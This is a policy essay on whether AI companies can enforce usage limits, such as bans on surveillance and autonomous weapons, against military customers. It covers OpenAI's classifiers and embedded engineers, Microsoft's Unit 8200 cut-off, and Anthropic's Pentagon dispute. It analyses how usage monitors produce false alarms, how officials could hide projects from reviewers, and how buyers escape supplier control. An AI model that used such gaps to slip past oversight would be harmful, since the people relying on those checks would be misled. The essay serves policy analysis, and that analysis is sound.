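OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons from the cloud, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. The argument is good when applied to a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio, but weaker for a ship or base with a reliable connection, where a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the order to fire. Keeping the model in the cloud does nothing to prevent surveillance, since analysts would run the model in a data centre anyway.

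The surveillance limit therefore depends heavily on the classifiers, and when forbidden requests are rare, most of a classifier's alerts can be false. Suppose the Pentagon sends a million requests a day, of which 100 belong to a forbidden surveillance project. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand permitted requests would produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be correct.

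These figures are invented, but they show why the response to an alert matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. If the system blocks every flagged request, it interrupts about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day, some of them perhaps urgent. If it only reports them, analysts get their answers without waiting for a reviewer to check the flagged requests. On a classified network, the reviewer needs a security clearance and permission to see the specific project. Officials could keep a sensitive project from OpenAI's reviewers by withholding that permission, unless the contract guarantees access.

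### Engineers on site

OpenAI also promised that cleared engineers would work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A person can notice a project's purpose, which a classifier may miss if it checks one request at a time. An engineer who helped the analyst load the location records would probably realise that the phones were American.

The contract papers obtained by The Intercept confirm that OpenAI will embed engineers, who may work in "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components". But the released text describes their job as helping government employees install and use the system. Any power they have to inspect or object may be in the blacked-out section on "System Oversight".

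Even with that power, the engineers would see only a small part of what the military does. The Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. An engineer who saw something alarming might also be unable to describe it to managers who lack the right clearance, and would have to keep working with the officials involved.

### What outsiders can verify about OpenAI's safeguards

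Outsiders can compare OpenAI's public promises with the contract extracts it has published, but cannot tell what the classifiers look for, whether they block requests, who reads the alerts or whether the Pentagon can demand exceptions.

The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told one critic online that she was not "obligated to share contract language". Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, said that only releasing the contract would clear things up. The contract would show what OpenAI may do, but not whether its classifiers work. An independent tester with a security clearance would have to check that.

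Amodei was blunter, calling the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information published and Lin's ruling quotes. He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is not independent evidence.

CNBC reported that Altman told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. Both claims could be true if Hegseth decides which operations to run and OpenAI decides which requests its system will answer. But the published text does not settle whose decision prevails when the stack blocks a request that Hegseth considers lawful.

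### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft held a military customer to a limit on mass surveillance in September 2025. Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited this use, and its own cloud held the data, but the company acted only after journalists exposed the surveillance.

The customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency. The project followed a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander, according to a *Guardian* report carried in the Irish Examiner (*Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*). The unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in a "customised and segregated area" of Microsoft's Azure cloud (*Guardian*, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Sources said the unit's slogan for the project was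 "A million calls an hour" and described as much as 8,000 terabytes of data in a Dutch data centre.

Microsoft had already missed this once. According to SecurityWeek, the Associated Press had reported that several Azure subscriptions were linked to Unit 8200. In May that year, Microsoft (2025) said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

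On 6 August the *Guardian* and two Israeli partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published more precise allegations. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators did not read any of the ministry's data, because Microsoft promises customers not to look at their content in such cases. They examined Microsoft's business records, including accounts, emails and internal messages. These contained evidence that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the reporting.

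In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. He acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources with information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft kept the rest of the relationship. Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the September decision "an important first step" and noted that it restricted specific technologies used by one unit.

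Microsoft could end its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance may have continued, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft's action stopped it. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

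Microsoft's local staff were not a reliable safeguard either. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal review of the branch's defence ties, according to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel*. JNS relayed a report that several managers in the branch's government division had also left, and that some uses of the cloud had breached Microsoft's transparency requirements. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that Microsoft's final report did not mention the departures. In that report, Microsoft did promise to re-examine how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries, which suggests that secrecy duties may have made it harder for headquarters to learn what local staff knew. Microsoft has also given employees a way to report concerns anonymously.

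The case shows that a supplier can sometimes detect mass surveillance without reading a customer's data. Storing an entire population's phone calls takes so much space that it shows up in the supplier's records. The analyst's protest list would be harder to detect this way, because a supplier can't tell from a large bill for AI use whose phones the model was used to analyze. An AI company would have even less evidence if the Pentagon or a contractor ran the servers.

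Microsoft was also in a stronger position than Anthropic. It controlled the servers, could disable particular subscriptions without ending the whole contract, and faced pressure from employees and investors to act. A limited cut-off is a more believable threat than complete withdrawal because a supplier can use it without disrupting work it approves of. Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he also warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during the phase-out.

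### Why stronger control invites exclusion

Lawfare described Microsoft's decision as evidence that private companies, as well as governments, may use "kill switches". Even a defence ministry that never intends to spy on civilians could reasonably worry that a supplier will misjudge an operation, or give in to its staff, and cut off a service that soldiers need.

In a court declaration of 17 March 2026, the Pentagon's Emil Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future versions. At a hearing that month, a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said the worry was that Anthropic "will manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

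Anthropic answered the charge of sabotage by saying that it could not control Claude after delivery. This was a good defence, but in making it Anthropic also admitted that its bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare depended on the Pentagon's good faith. The D.C. Circuit then held that Anthropic still had enough influence to count as a risk, because it trained new versions of Claude.

By that reasoning, OpenAI should worry the Pentagon more than Anthropic does. A company that runs the cloud and updates the classifiers can cut off a function in the middle of a military operation, which Anthropic could not do. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and has not designated it a risk. Either the Pentagon cared less about technical control than about Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" clause, or OpenAI has less control in practice than its announcement suggests. The public record does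 not rule out either explanation, and both may be partly true.

A buyer can escape a supplier's control by running models on its own servers, especially models whose weights it can download. Each time a supplier cuts off access to enforce a usage limit, other governments have more reason to do the same. A company may therefore be able to enforce limits this way only a few times before its customers move to models it can't shut off.

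A third party could ease this conflict by doing the monitoring. For example, the Pentagon's inspector general could review the risk scores that Claude Gov already recorded and investigate the worst cases. The supplier would learn only of confirmed breaches, and nobody outside the government could interrupt an operation. The analyst might still get the list of protesters, but someone with the power to investigate would have a record of the request. This check would depend on the inspector general's independence, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025.

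## Which usage limits AI companies can hold

By the end of April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all sought contract language from the Pentagon against mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI and Google settled for weaker wording, while Anthropic insisted on a binding ban and lost its military business. Anthropic said "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and its position has not changed. But the Pentagon can still analyse Americans' data with another company's model.

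A company can hold a limit by never agreeing to the forbidden use of its own models, though this may not prevent the use. Prevention is much harder and usually takes help from rivals or the law.

### Five questions from the cases

The earlier disputes suggest five questions to ask about any usage limit.

1. Does existing law already support it? Messaging companies kept their exemption from wiretap design because Congress had written it into a statute. In Britain, where ministers had a statute on their side, Apple withdrew a security feature.
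2. Do rivals share it? Google's exit from Project Maven changed little because other companies took the work.
3. Can the company detect a breach? Microsoft needed journalists to tell it what Unit 8200 was storing, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.
4. Can the buyer easily replace the supplier? Only Apple could sign software for an iPhone, while the Pentagon had several other AI companies to call.
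5. Can the company afford to lose the customer? Yahoo gave in when it faced a fine that would double every week. Anthropic could manage without a contract worth at most $100 million a year.

The first question matters most, because a law binds the customers of every supplier and does not depend on a company noticing the breach. Neither answer to the fourth clearly favors the company, because a buyer that cannot replace its supplier has to bargain but also has more reason to coerce it. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act when Claude was hard to replace, and the FBI dropped its case against Apple once it had another way into the phone.

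The table applies the questions to a US government customer that runs the model on its own classified network. All entries except those in the last column are judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Limit | Law supports it | Rivals share it | Company can detect a breach | Buyer can easily replace the supplier | Company can afford refusal | What has happened to it |
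| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes | Kept |
| High-stakes automated decisions about people | Partly | Yes, if a human review is enough | Rarely | Yes | Probably | Narrowed |
| Mass domestic surveillance | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Depends on its defence sales | Kept by Anthropic, qualified at OpenAI and Google |
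| Weapons that select and attack targets without human approval | Barely | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Depends on its defence sales | Kept by Anthropic, qualified at OpenAI and Google |
| Offensive cyber operations | No, if an agency has authority | No | Rarely | Not easily | Untested | Dropped for the military by Anthropic, kept for the public |
| All military work | A company may normally decline to sell | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if most customers are civilian | Dropped by OpenAI and Meta |

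### The limits with most legal support

The ban on helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons is the safest of these limits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all have some version of it in their general policies. Federal law makes it a crime to develop such weapons, and the United States has joined treaties against both kinds, so an "any lawful use" clause still excludes almost everything the ban covers. No American administration has publicly asked a company to drop the ban, so its survival is weak evidence of how firmly companies would resist such a request.

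Nuclear weapons are different because the United States lawfully builds them. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply a model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs warheads, for research that includes nuclear security. Anthropic developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the federal agency that oversees the weapons laboratories. Companies and the government agree on keeping dangerous nuclear knowledge from terrorists, but a company that refused to help maintain American warheads would be in the same position as one that refused any other military work.

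Companies have already narrowed their limits on automated decisions about people. OpenAI's 2023 policy ruled out high-risk government decision-making in areas such as law enforcement and asylum. Its October 2025 policy bans automating high-stakes decisions in those areas only when there is no human review, and Google's policy similarly calls for human supervision. The limit in OpenAI's Pentagon contract is narrower still, because it bars using the models to make high-stakes decisions only where existing rules already require human approval.

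The law gives this limit some support in civilian agencies. The Supreme Court held in 1970 that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare benefits. Michigan's automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and the state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. An agency's lawyers may therefore want a person involved as much as the supplier does.

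A company can probably hold the requirement for human review, but it will struggle to ensure that the review is meaningful. An official who approves 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The company can see, at most, that a person clicked "approve". The limit is even weaker in national security work, because a person whom an agency puts on a secret watch list may never learn of the decision and so be unable to challenge it.

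### The two limits Anthropic kept

Of the contested limits, AI companies have the best chance of holding the one on mass domestic surveillance. Three leading suppliers have publicly objected to such surveillance in some form, the Pentagon says it has no interest in it, and OpenAI's March amendment shows that officials will sometimes accept a restriction that goes beyond what the law clearly prohibits.

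The word "mass" is still a weakness in a ban on mass surveillance, since nobody has said how many people must be monitored for the ban to apply. A ban on analysing purchased location records of Americans without a court order would cover less, but officials would find it harder to reinterpret and an inspector could check compliance. OpenAI's wording on purchased data is a partial step toward this kind of specific limit.

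The limit on fully autonomous weapons has less support. Google has dropped its 2018 weapons pledge, and OpenAI's contractual limit applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Even if every frontier company refused to let its models be used this way, the effect might be smaller than it seems, because an autonomous weapon does not need a general-purpose model. Small onboard programs already let some Ukrainian drones steer themselves to a target after losing radio contact.

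Anthropic's main argument for this limit is that Claude is not yet reliable enough, so the company can probably keep the limit on its own models for a few years and then relax it without contradicting itself. A permanent ban would need a different argument, such as the danger that a few officials could use force without needing soldiers to carry out their orders.

### Cyber operations and military work in general

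By January 2026, before the ultimatum, Anthropic had dropped its ban on offensive cyber operations for military customers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's general policies still forbid the public from using their models to break into computers, as does the law. But the federal computer crime statute exempts authorised work by intelligence and police agencies, and no supplier's published Pentagon terms ban offensive cyber operations.

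A company might have more bargaining power over government hacking than over surveillance, because few models are good enough for the hardest hacking work. The NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos while the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude. No company has publicly tried to use that power to stop government hacking, and a company would find such use very hard to detect, because an analyst looking for a flaw to fix asks much the same questions as one looking for a flaw to exploit. Companies can enforce a limit on hacking against everyone else, but probably not against a government that has legal authority to hack.

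Refusing all military work is the easiest limit for a single company to apply because it only has to check who the customer is, although contractors and downloadable models complicate that. OpenAI has given up this ban, but its October 2025 policy still requires the company's approval for national security and intelligence uses, so it can still screen those customers.

A company that never supplied the military would also be in less danger than Anthropic was. The Pentagon would not depend on its product, and excluding it from work it had already declined would do it little harm, at least if few of its customers were defence contractors. But refusing would barely affect what the military does, because eight other companies have agreed to supply it, and the company would give up any chance to negotiate over particular uses. That may be acceptable to a company that mainly wants to avoid being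 involved itself.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost the Pentagon agreement and, for a time, most of its other federal business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also described how a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", though these inquiries do not show how many customers left.

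When Anthropic sued in March, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, predicted that the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. He had allowed for the chance that each customer would read the measures as broadly as possible. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes his warning that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse" if the measures stood. Anthropic also expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon.

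Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales projected over a year) instead rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News. The Miami Herald reported that private-sector growth had accelerated. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO* put the company's valuation at $965 billion after a funding round that spring.

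Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. He considers that growth slow by Anthropic's standards and mainly blames the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's. He does not list the Pentagon among the causes. Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it could survive a bad year.

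These figures do not disprove Rao's prediction, because Lin suspended the broadest measures less than three weeks after Rao made it, and a company can grow quickly while still losing sales. They do show that growth made the predicted loss much smaller relative to revenue. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would equal about 11 weeks of revenue at February's rate of sales, but only 16 days at the third quarter's rate. Amodei could not have known this when he refused, and a company with flat sales would have faced a much harder choice.

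Anthropic's S-1, its stock market filing of October 2026, still describes the designation as a risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from a version that Reuters saw before publication. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also says the dispute could harm the company's reputation however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

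*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the filing also lists risks of retaliation outside procurement, including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in visa decisions for staff. Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy despite these risks.

Anthropic had reason to emphasize harm in both the court papers and the filing. In court, it had to show that it was suffering harm. A company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus can face shareholder lawsuits, so its lawyers include almost everything, and Anthropic's risk section runs to about 94 pages. The revenue figures are better evidence of what has happened so far. The warnings are still relevant because the D.C. Circuit could make matters worse.

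The most damaging government action of the year may have been unrelated to usage limits. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dismissed White House concerns that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Those concerns differ from the Pentagon's complaint, and no public evidence shows that Commerce was punishing Anthropic for the February dispute. Still, any AI company considering refusing a government demand now knows that the government can take its main products off the market within days.

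Refusing also brought Anthropic some benefits. The dispute helped Claude reach the top of the app charts, and Semafor thought that most of Anthropic's conflicts with Washington had improved its standing with the engineers it wants to hire. Those engineers are scarce and expensive, so that better standing could be worth more than a defence contract, though nobody has measured it.

### Support from rivals' staff and trade groups

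Anthropic's supporters in court were unusually varied. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would chill debate among the people who best understand the technology. At the D.C. Circuit, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities. Other briefs came from 149 former judges, a group of retired senior military officers and former service secretaries, and a coalition that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. The America First Policy Institute, Thayer's organisation, says its brief was the only one supporting the government.

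The trade groups' support was limited to a supplier's right to refuse terms without punishment, a right that a company can defend even if it signs the clause Anthropic refused. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with three other associations, objected that the Pentagon had turned an argument over commercial terms into a finding that affected the whole industry. It warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk.

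The warning has not come true among the largest AI suppliers. Within weeks of the brief, eight had agreed to provide AI for classified networks. The effect on smaller companies is unknown, because those that quietly decide not to bid would leave no record.

Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that defence officials were furious about Amodei's public statement because they thought he was appealing to engineers at other companies, which could "poison the well" for later deals. They felt that if he only wanted to leave, he should have done so quietly.

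Refusing quietly, without publicity, might well have done Anthropic less harm. But other companies cannot copy a refusal they have not heard about, so publicity is also the main way a limit becomes a norm. The officials' anger suggests they understood this. So far, publicity has won Anthropic more support from employees at rival companies than from those companies' sales departments.

### Where the comparison with encryption and Apple works

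The encryption companies and Apple are the usual precedents for Anthropic's refusal. Lee and colleagues argue that all three disputes involve the same engineering problem, in which changing a safety feature for one powerful user creates a weakness for everybody.

The back-door argument applied to the software that the FBI wanted from Apple, but it fits Anthropic's case badly. Claude Gov was a separate model for national security customers, so deleting two sentences from its terms of use would not have weakened the version that schools and shops use. A permissive military model would be more dangerous if someone stole it, but that is a reason to guard it well. Anthropic's better arguments concerned reliability and the rights of the people under surveillance.

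Another difference is that the government was Anthropic's customer, whereas it had regulated encryption companies and obtained a court order against Apple. The encryption companies and Apple could argue that officials lacked the legal power to make their demands. Anthropic could not argue this about the "any lawful use" clause itself, because nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose what it buys.

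The older cases about resisting the state became more relevant once the government began punishing Anthropic. Courts give the government extra freedom when it manages its own employees and contractors, but Judge Lin refused to apply that standard. She held that the measures against Anthropic were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". On that view, the government stopped acting as a customer when it tried to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and private companies.

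Copying helped the encryption companies but works against AI companies. The government wanted to restrict encryption, but once a strong encryption program was on the internet, anyone could use it and the government could not recall it. In 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon wanted more AI. If a capable model's weights are available to download, the Pentagon can copy them and run the model without asking anyone's permission.

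The best frontier models are not available that way, and the military needs new versions as they appear, so a supplier keeps some influence that a seller of encryption software never had. This also gives officials a reason to distrust the supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The FBI could have tested software from Apple by seeing whether it unlocked the phone. The Pentagon can test each new model, but it can never try every request a soldier might make.

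Apple refused to build the software the FBI wanted, and that was enough to prevent its use because the FBI could not use software that did not exist. Anthropic had already built and delivered Claude Gov when it refused to permit certain uses, so only a promise prevented them. It also could not claim that compliance would take months of engineering, since deleting a contract term takes almost no time.

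One part of the dispute resembles Apple's. If Claude's training made it decline a lawful task, and the government ordered Anthropic to supply a model that would do it, engineers would have to train that model. Anthropic could then argue about burden and compelled speech much as Apple did, and TechNet's brief already describes the Pentagon's demand as compelling a company to alter an "expressive product". An AI company that wants Apple's kind of protection would do better to leave a capability out of its models than to forbid its use in a contract. This is difficult because the skills that make a model good at surveillance also make it good at ordinary research.

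### Can any private limit survive a determined government?

One argument that AI companies cannot hold usage limits against a government is that it has several ways to respond. It can buy from a competitor, change the law, compel the company or exclude it, and if one method fails it can try another. Yahoo eventually gave in, as did Apple in Britain. Anthropic did not, and by mid-June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers' models (Fortune, 2026). That is the Pentagon's own count, and the easiest tasks probably moved first, but the shift took less than four months.

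Governments also have more time than companies do, and a company has to win every confrontation to keep a limit in place. If a limit has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each confrontation, and the confrontations are independent, its chance of surviving ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Between confrontations, the company's executives may leave, its investors may lose patience, or a rival may offer to do the work. Even a government that is not tyrannical may keep pushing, because officials often have respectable reasons for wanting control of a military system.

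The claim that a determined government can overcome any company's limits cannot be disproved if every limit that survives is taken as proof that the government was not determined enough. In practice, governments have other priorities, and pressuring a company has drawbacks for them. Apple has still not written the software that the FBI demanded in 2016, and the Clinton administration gave way on encryption once its policy became too hard to sustain.

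Different parts of a government can also disagree. In April 2026, the White House was discussing cooperation with Anthropic while the Pentagon was excluding it. A company whose products other parts of the government want can wait for such a disagreement. The ten confrontations in the calculation above may not be independent, because surviving one dispute can make the next one easier, as Apple's refusal in 2016 probably did.

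A limit may also be worth keeping even if it lasts only a few years. Intelligence officials in the 1990s thought it worthwhile merely to delay strong encryption. An AI company that keeps its models out of domestic surveillance until Congress acts would achieve a similar delay in favor of privacy, provided that its models are much better than the alternatives during that time.

The pessimists are mostly right that companies can't hold limits on what a buyer does with a model it already has, since the buyer can ignore the limit in secret or find another supplier. Their case is weaker for things a company has never built, and for limits that rivals share and a statute supports. Both of Anthropic's limits are currently of the first kind, but Congress could change that by passing a law that supports them.
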